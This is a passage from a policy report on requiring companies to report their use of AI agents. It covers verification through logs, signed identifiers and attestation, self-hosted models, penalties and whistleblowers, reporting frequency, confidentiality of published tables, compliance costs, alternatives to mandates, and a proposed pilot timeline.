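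Companies can underreport without being dishonest. Nearly all the errors at the 20 plants were underestimates. Independent mistakes would have produced more overestimates, so a likely cause is the standard formulas that many companies use. The same thing could happen with agents if a regulator published an official number of calls per run for companies that have to estimate their runs from their calls. If the number were too high, every company that used it would understate its runs. Auditors should therefore start with figures that companies mark as estimated, and test any common formula against measured runs each year.

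### Logs, identifiers and other technical evidence

Technical records can make an audit faster and harder to deceive. The most basic are activity logs, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators also need documentation of the system and information about its tools. Suppose the fictional agent pays a hotel twice. The log shows two payment requests, but perhaps only the payment tool's records show that the first one succeeded and the confirmation never arrived. Without those records, an investigator might blame the model for a fault in the connection.

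Most agent software can keep some kind of log, but keeping complete logs is still hard for large deployments. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to the cost of storing every step, to data spread among companies that don't share it, and to the lack of a common format. They recommend keeping detailed logs only where the stakes are high, much as network engineers may record one data packet in a thousand. That is sensible for details, but if a company logged only some of its runs, nobody could check the total. Recording one 200-character line for each of the 40 million runs would take up only about 8 gigabytes.

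Agent identifiers label the requests that an agent sends to services such as airlines and banks. If the label included the set-up number, the payment processor could separate the fictional agent's payments from employees' payments. But a dishonest company could copy another agent's label. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify labels, as they already do for secure websites. The agent would sign each request with a secret key, and the service would check the signature against the certificate. Payment networks and web security companies have begun introducing signed identifiers, mainly for agents that shop or browse, but no scheme covers agents in general.

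A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. After each entry, the software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. It includes that fingerprint in the next entry, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. If someone later changes a payment from £840 to £480, every fingerprint from that point on stops matching. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so every day it has to sign the latest fingerprint and send it to an outsider, such as the regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about customers. Public logs of website certificates already use a similar method, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would call for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions.

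Hardware attestation checks the program that does the counting. A special chip takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key the chip's maker can vouch for. The regulator compares this fingerprint with that of an approved counting program. If they match, the company did not replace the program with one that skips every tenth run. Cloud companies already rent out machines with this feature. However, researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips when they had physical access to the machines, and a company that owns its machines has that access.

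Privacy-preserving totals let a regulator add up companies' figures without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose three companies had 24, 10 and 6 incidents. Each company splits its number into two parts that look random and sends one part to each of two separate offices.

| | Sent to office A | Sent to office B | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 912 | −888 | 24 |
| Second company | −305 | 315 | 10 |
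| Third company | 47 | −41 | 6 |
| Total | 654 | −614 | 40 |

Neither office can work out any company's number unless the two collude, but their totals add up to 40. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to calculate pay gaps without revealing their payrolls. Chan and colleagues mention another approach, differential privacy, which adds a small random amount to published statistics so that nobody can infer an individual record. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

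Both methods would be useful for sharing statistics between countries or publishing them. They are a poor substitute for the reports themselves, because a regulator that sees only a total can't tell which company to inspect.

No survey shows how widely companies use these methods for agents, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Maturity in 2026 |
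|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the company's software recorded about a run | That the log is complete or unaltered | Common, but without a shared format |
| Signed agent identifiers | Which certified agent made a request | That a request without a label came from a person | Early commercial use |
| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody changed an entry after the fingerprint left the company | That the entry was true, or that every run has one | Well established elsewhere, but not standard for agents |
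| Hardware attestation | That an approved program ran on a genuine chip | That the company ran no agents on other machines | On sale, but unproven for regulatory reports |
| Privacy-preserving totals | The sum of the figures that companies submitted | That those figures were true | In use for some statistics, but unproven for agents |

None of these methods can prove that a company has no other agents. A regulator would learn more from simple logs and a comparison with the developer's bill than from an advanced chip on one machine. Regulators could reasonably require tamper-evident logs for second-tier agents soon, since the technology is cheap, and trial hardware attestation before any law depends on it.

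### Agents that companies host themselves

Most of these checks fail when a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. No developer bills for the calls, and no outside platform holds the logs. The company can still produce a tamper-evident log, but it decides which runs to include.

If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider's records can at least set an upper limit on the number of runs. Suppose the fictional travel company rents ten machines, each of which can complete at most 20 runs a minute. Together they could complete about 105 million runs in a year. A report of 200 million would therefore be false, but a report of 40 million could be false too, because the company could have made 80 million. The cloud provider also can't easily tell an agent from any other program.

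Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could identify very large deployments and ask those customers to show that they keep proper records. They warn that this could expose sensitive information about users, especially because a few providers dominate the market. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking only for machine hours per business customer, not what the machines did.

Companies that supply tools have more useful records, since even a self-hosted agent needs a bank to make payments. Chan and colleagues propose that banks and other services could refuse requests from agents without a trusted identifier. But an agent can use an ordinary website and pass for a human customer. Strict rules could also push people towards a few approved suppliers. Starting with a few high-risk services, such as large bank transfers, would be safer.

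| Check | Model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's bill | Close estimate of runs | None | None |
| Cloud records | Usually little use | Upper limit only | None |
| Payment processor's records | Count of payments | Count of payments | Count of payments |
| Sample from the company's logs | Tests logged runs only | Tests logged runs only | Tests logged runs only |

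An agent that works entirely inside one organisation leaves no record outside it. If a hospital runs its own model on its own server and lets it change patients' records, no bank or developer can count those changes. An inspector would have to visit, check which accounts can edit the records and compare the edits with staff rotas. The inspector could start with any account that made thousands of edits at three in the morning and belongs to no one on duty.

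### Signatures, whistleblowers and penalties

Requiring an executive to sign the report works best if the law states what the signatory must check. Otherwise the executive can claim to have trusted the staff who filled it in. At the fictional travel company, the signatory could be required to confirm that someone had compared the runs with the developer's bill, asked every department for a list of its agents and explained any gap above 5%. An executive who signed without doing so would be responsible for the omission even if the figures were right.

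Lawmakers also have to decide when a company may change its figures. According to ProPublica, US companies certify their toxic-release reports but may revise them at any time. This makes honest corrections easy, but lets a company leave a false figure in place until someone asks about it. The regulator should keep every version with its date and the reason for the change, and treat a correction more leniently if the company makes it before anyone asks.

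Employees may be the only people who know about a hidden agent. They also know when a manager has discouraged them from recording incidents. Such pressure is one reason employers' injury logs are so incomplete. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers from retaliation, but it would not cover an accountant at a travel company. British law protects workers who report wrongdoing to an official body on a government list, so a new AI regulator would need to be added to it. Protection should extend to contractors, who often build and maintain a company's agents.

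Some regulators also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards could be useful for self-hosted agents, where few other checks work. They would also attract weak or mistaken tips that someone would have to investigate.

A fine deters concealment only if it is large enough to make up for the cases the regulator misses. Suppose the fictional company would save £300,000 by hiding an agent, and the regulator would discover this one time in five. The expected fine has to exceed the saving, so the fine must be more than £1.5 million. Better checks would allow smaller fines. If the regulator discovered half the cases, a fine above £600,000 would be enough.

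AI laws already penalise some false reports. Under the EU AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide yearly turnover. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a high maximum fine does little if the regulator can't prove that a figure was wrong. ProPublica reports that when the EPA penalises companies over toxic-release reports, it is nearly always for failing to file them rather than for filing false ones, because estimates are so hard to disprove. Requiring companies to keep their logs would make it easier to prove that a deployment figure is false.

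Penalties should also depend on the fault. For a first honest mistake, a correction is usually enough. A company that used a convenient definition should recalculate its earlier reports, and pay a fine if the regulator had already told it which definition to use. Concealment deserves the highest fines, and deliberate falsification could justify prosecution. The penalty for not filing must also be high, or a company with something to hide would do better not to file.

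## Deciding how often to report, who sees the data and who bears the cost

Figures on AI agents can go out of date within months, and old figures mislead even if they were accurate when collected. Frequent reports would be more current, but each one takes staff time at the company and the regulator. Some figures would also help competitors or attackers, so a law has to specify who may see them.

### How often companies should file

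Suppose the use of agents doubles every four months and a regulator publishes its yearly figures six months after the year ends. If agents made 100 million runs in December, they would make about 283 million in June, when the public first sees the December figure:

2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

The December figure then becomes more outdated until the next one replaces it a year later. The table gives the factor by which the newest public figure would understate current use.

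| Schedule | On the day of publication | Just before the next publication |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, with a six-month delay | 2.8 | 23 |
| Yearly, with a three-month delay | 1.7 | 13 |
| Quarterly, with a one-month delay | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Continuous | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The four-month doubling time is an assumption. In Stein's data, monthly downloads of agent tools doubled in under two months, though downloads are a poor measure of use. If use doubled only every two years, a six-month-old figure would be too low by a factor of 1.2, and yearly reports would be enough for most purposes.

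A reporting delay doesn't distort incident rates for past years, because the incidents and the runs come from the same months. The delay matters when a regulator has to act at once, because dividing June's incidents by December's runs would make agents look 2.8 times as dangerous as they are.

Delays of this length already happen. US oil pipeline operators have until 15 June to report on the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *Gas Pipelines Get Routine Info Collection Refresh*, and PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, has moved to give some gas facilities the same deadline. INGAA, a trade association for gas pipeline companies, supported the later date, while the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, opposed it. A few extra months matter much less for pipelines than they would for agents.

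A live feed from companies' logs would remove the delay, but it would deliver figures faster than a regulator's staff could use them. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives a similar reason for ending the one-day deadline for serious crashes. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often didn't follow up until several days later. For less serious crashes of automated vehicles, NHTSA still requires monthly rather than quarterly reports, because carmakers can change how a car drives with a software update. Companies can change agents just as quickly, but quarterly reports should be enough for them, because incident reports would cover dangerous faults and a quarterly count of runs would rarely be off by more than a factor of two.

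A full report every year and a short count every quarter would suit agents best. For each set-up, the count would give the number of runs, the number of actions that changed something, and the peak number of copies. Software can produce all three, so companies could file within 15 days of the end of the quarter, the deadline the Commerce Department proposed for AI developers in the Federal Register (2024). Describing an agent's purpose and carrying out a drill require people, so those fields can wait for the yearly report. The regulator would still learn of a new agent early, because the deployer would need a set-up number for it.

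Companies should also file when they have nothing to report. NHTSA no longer requires a monthly report from companies that had no crashes, and AAMVA, the association of US motor vehicle administrators, describes this in draft comments as a saving with little effect on safety. Dropping the report is reasonable for crashes, but without one, a regulator counting deployments couldn't tell a company that ran no agents from one that forgot to file. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required a company to confirm for seven quarters after its last activity that it had nothing to report. Companies reporting on agents could confirm this with a single click.

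### Who should see the figures

A regulator could publish every report, publish only totals, or publish totals and let approved researchers study the details. NHTSA comes close to full publication. It posts crash reports online every month after removing personal details and anything a company claims as confidential business information, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). By contrast, the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to keep all the information it collected confidential.

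Full publication would let journalists and customers check a company's figures. It could also create public pressure, which probably helped to reduce toxic emissions. But competitors could use a company's run count to see how fast its product is growing. Rival model developers could see which companies to approach from the models they use, and attackers could exploit details of the agents' permissions.

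Ideally, the regulator would publish totals by sector, model developer and autonomy level, along with the names of all companies that filed. Employees, customers and competitors could then notice a missing name. The regulator would keep each company's details private but let approved researchers work with them under supervision.

#### How a small cell can reveal a customer

Totals can also reveal a company's secrets. The fictional table below shows agent runs in millions, by industry and by the developer of the model. In this example, only one ferry company uses Developer B's model.

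| Industry | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Travel agencies | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Ferry companies | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 142 | 98 | 240 |

If Developer A supplies all the other ferry companies, it can work out which one is Developer B's customer and that the account generates 3 million runs a year. Developer A's sales staff could then contact that company the next day.

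Statistical agencies often withhold a cell in a published table if it covers fewer than three companies. If it covered two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Agencies may also withhold a cell in which one company accounts for nearly all of the activity.

Withholding only the 3 would not protect the ferry company, because anyone could subtract the 12 from the row total of 15. If the agency also withheld the 12, a reader could still find the 3 by subtracting the other figures in Developer B's column from the column total (98 − 45 − 50 = 3). The agency therefore has to withhold at least four cells, such as both figures for ferries and both for hotels. A reader could then work out only that the ferry company made between 0 and 15 million runs.

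Merging hotels and ferries into one category would also work and would leave no gaps in the table. The agency must compare each new table with earlier ones too. If one company starts to file and the others' figures barely change, a reader can estimate the new company's figure by subtracting last quarter's total from this quarter's.

#### Access for researchers

Researchers would need each company's figures, not just published totals, to answer some useful questions, such as whether companies whose staff approve payments in four seconds have more incidents. Nicholas discusses how researchers could study chat logs without receiving copies. A company could run a researcher's calculations itself, or the researcher could work in a data clean room, a controlled system that lets only approved results out. He warns that such safeguards may not be enough for conversations, but deployment reports contain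 none, so the risk is much lower. The regulator should run the clean room, because a company could refuse a calculation that might embarrass it.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The law should list in advance which fields are confidential, or companies will claim that all of them are. NHTSA limits which details a company can claim as confidential, and gave notice that it would publish the rest. The law also has to give the regulator the power to keep data confidential. PHMSA acknowledges that it has no authority to guarantee confidentiality for its annual reports on oil pipelines. This causes little trouble because PHMSA considers nothing in those reports sensitive, but a report on a bank's agents would contain sensitive information.

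Removing names can protect individuals, but regulators disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OSHA's *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) cut back electronic filing of detailed injury records to reduce paperwork and protect workers' privacy. OSHA (2023) again required detailed records from listed industries and planned to publish some of the data without names or contact details. Deployment reports raise fewer privacy problems because they contain totals, but a total for a clinic with three patients could still identify someone. The rules for small cells should therefore apply to people as well as companies.

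A central file of agents and their permissions would be valuable to attackers because it would show which companies let an agent transfer £10,000 without approval and how many minutes each would need to stop it. Senator Warner's proposed registry of trusted agents, which CBS News reported, could create a similar target.

Government files of this kind have attracted attackers before. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, told chemical companies that an intruder had broken into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool between 23 and 26 January 2024. The tool held chemical sites' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but warned that the intruder may have accessed it.

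The regulator could limit the damage from a break-in by keeping company names in one system and the details of each set-up in another, storing spending limits as ranges, and deleting old permissions once it no longer needs them. It should test these precautions before collecting real data. In 2024, the Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" but was still asking the public how to store it.

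### What the reports would cost

Official estimates of the time needed to complete other forms range from minutes to hundreds of hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 SOII Long Form*, a survey of workplace injuries, takes 30 minutes on average and from 10 minutes to 5 hours in individual cases. PHMSA estimates 20 hours for an annual report on an oil pipeline. The Commerce Department expected its AI rule to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report.

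The table uses these figures to estimate the yearly work for three fictional companies.

| | Large developer | Travel company | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 40 internal set-ups | One second-tier agent | One agent, core fields only |
| Full yearly report | 800 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Four quarterly counts | 80 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Drills, checks before signing and regulator's questions | 120 hours | 26 hours | None |
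| Total per year | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 6 hours |
| Labour cost | $126,000 | $6,300 | $760 |
| Extra work in the first year | 2,000 hours | 100 hours | 6 hours |

The estimate assumes 20 hours per set-up for the developer and the travel company, the same figure as for a pipeline. It assumes 5 hours for the small deployer, which is the top of the range for the injury survey. The hours for quarterly counts, checks and first-year work are guesses. The labour cost uses NHTSA's rate of $126.29 an hour for a mix of engineers, managers and lawyers. That rate is probably too high for a small company. The table leaves out audits and the work of matching a developer's model calls to its customers' set-up numbers.

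First estimates of reporting time can be far too low. NHTSA initially expected its crash reports to take 12,539 hours a year. After five months of reports, NHTSA (2021) raised the figure to 31,319, partly because companies said how long the work took and partly because the rules had changed. The same proportional increase would raise the estimates here to 2,500 hours a year for the large developer and 15 for the small deployer.

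NHTSA has since reduced its estimate to 19,208 hours for about 110 companies because it dropped some fields and duplicate reports, and because companies now have more experience. The agency allows two hours per crash report. The notice on the form gives 30 minutes, which may cover only filling in the form, not gathering the facts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, and the Texas Department of Transportation were among those who questioned the estimates, but NHTSA kept them.

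If a country had 10 large developers, 500 companies like the fictional travel company and 5,000 small deployers, they would spend 65,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 3% of the 2.16 million hours that omb.report's *Information Collection Request* lists for workplace injury records in the United States. Small deployers would account for nearly half of the 65,000 hours, which is a good reason to let platforms file for them.

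Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the Commerce Department's proposal in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). Omaar warned that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models. Requiring deployers to report would avoid most of this burden, because volunteers who publish a model wouldn't have to count how other people use it.

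#### The regulator's own costs

NHTSA expects its staff to spend 15 minutes on three-quarters of crash reports and two hours on the rest. For 9,574 reports a year, that comes to 6,582 hours and about $708,000. The estimate covers only the first reading, not the investigations that follow.

At the same pace, the 5,510 yearly reports in the example above would take about 3,800 hours to read, enough work for two full-time employees. The regulator would also need people to secure the database, answer questions about definitions, prepare the public tables and carry out audits. If that took another 18 employees, the team of 20 would cost about $4.3 million a year at NHTSA's hourly rate for an analyst, not including computers and inspections.

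A legislature can easily create a reporting duty without funding the staff to administer it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would have the EPA collect yearly environmental reports from large AI data centres but authorises no extra money. Charging the companies that file would avoid this problem. The 10 developers could pay $200,000 each and the 500 second-tier companies $4,600 each, which would cover the $4.3 million without charging small deployers.

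### Alternatives to a reporting duty

#### Voluntary disclosure

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association, recommends that governments adapt existing frameworks to agents according to risk and setting. "We're still learning about the impacts of agentic AI," says Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president of policy, in ExecutiveGov's *ITI Urges Policy Action to Address Agentic AI Risks, Strengthen Governance*. This is a serious argument for caution, because if lawmakers design a reporting form too early, it may measure the wrong things, as California's disengagement reports did. But ITI also urges policymakers to enforce transparency at every stage of the AI supply chain.

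Governments could learn faster if companies had to send them data, and few may do so by choice. NHTSA invites developers of automated vehicles to publish safety assessments but expects only four a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks OMB Nod to Keep Tracking Self-Driving Safety Data*. Each assessment takes about 600 hours and costs about $70,600, which may explain the low number. NHTSA has declined to make them compulsory. In health care, CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

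Some lawmakers have already abandoned voluntary reporting. A 2024 Senate bill on AI's environmental effects would have made reporting voluntary, but the 2026 version would require yearly reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts.

#### Sample surveys

A survey can give a reasonable national picture without requiring paperwork from most companies, as it does in general aviation. Companies may also answer more honestly if the law prevents inspectors from seeing their replies.

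A regulator cannot use confidential survey data to choose whom to inspect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury figures from individual workplaces, but a confidentiality law prevents it from giving them to OSHA. OSHA's *Improve Tracking Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* explains that the agency needs such figures for "inspection targeting and outreach purposes", so it collects its own. OSHA may, however, share its records with the Bureau. Similarly, a safety regulator for AI agents could pass its reports to the statistics office that surveys smaller companies.

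#### Reports only after incidents

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants reports to focus on critical incidents involving specific AI capabilities. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he says of disclosure mandates that "sometimes they can backfire, just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". He was discussing a national incident database, and a duty to report ordinary use would go further. He also warns that incident reports could lead to lawsuits.

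Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replies that taking part in such a system can help a company show in court that it acted responsibly. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good public statistics, people will blame careful companies for harm that careless ones cause. He says people trust aviation more because the government "knows on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly". His comparison supports collecting data on exposure, meaning how much agents are used, as well as on incidents.

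NHTSA provides a stronger argument against exposure data than Thierer does. It refused requests to collect mileage with crash reports because it uses the reports to find defects, not to compare companies, and can request mileage when it investigates. This approach works because NHTSA already knows which 106 companies its order covers. An AI regulator with only incident reports wouldn't know which other companies run the same kind of agent, so it wouldn't know whom to ask.

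Incident reports also depend on companies noticing and admitting faults. Consumer Reports complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the latest version of the crash order does little about underreporting. A company with 40 million agent runs and no reported incidents would stand out in deployment data, and an inspector could ask why.

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI incidents. A duty to report incidents is therefore worth having, though it can't replace deployment reports. Such a duty can also protect people directly. Riley (2026) reports in *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* that the Washington State Attorney General's Office has proposed that organisations tell residents when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to their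 personal information.

#### Existing regulators

Regulators that already supervise companies can act without a new law. After supervision by the ICO, ten large AI developers changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO has also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," says Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation.

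But a call for evidence collects answers only from those who choose to respond, and the ICO's remit is personal data. If banks, hospitals and travel companies all used the same model, a regulator responsible for just one of those sectors might not know. CSET similarly warns that separate incident-reporting rules for each state or field will probably produce inconsistent data. Existing regulators could still do much of the work if they all used the same form and sent the results to one office. This might be the cheapest option for a government that doesn't want to create a new agency.

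### The first two years

Running a pilot before thousands of companies have to use the form would show how long it takes to complete. The dates below assume that a law takes effect on 1 January 2028.

| Period | Companies | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: January to June 2028 | About 40 companies file a quarterly count and a trial full report, and record the hours each field takes | Compares the counts with developers' bills and tests the security of its database |
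| Revision: July to September 2028 | All companies can comment on the changes | Publishes the hours per field, clarifies definitions and drops fields that few companies could answer |
| Full duty: from October 2028 | Every covered company files quarterly counts, and a full report on the first 12 months by 31 December 2029 | Publishes totals, asks for corrections before it fines anyone for an honest mistake, and starts audits |
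| Lapse date: 30 September 2030 | Companies leave unused fields out of their second full report | Publishes the decisions that each remaining field has informed |

The regulator should choose the pilot companies itself. Volunteers would probably have better records than other companies, which would make the form look easier to complete than it is. The pilot should cover every large developer and a mix of deployers, including some that run open-weight models on their own machines.

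Under US law, approval for a federal data collection can't run for more than three years without renewal, and people can ignore a federal form that has no valid approval number (Labor Department notice, Federal Register, 2025). The approval covers the whole form, so a useless field can stay as long as the rest of the form is worth renewing. A law on deployment reports should instead set an expiration date for each field.

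Counts of runs and actions should be exempt from lapsing in 2030 because they become useful only after several years. The time needed to stop an agent may go unused simply because no emergency has occurred, so the regulator should be able to keep that field if it explains which emergency would require it. Before reviving a lapsed field, the regulator should have to name the decision the field would inform and ask for public comment.
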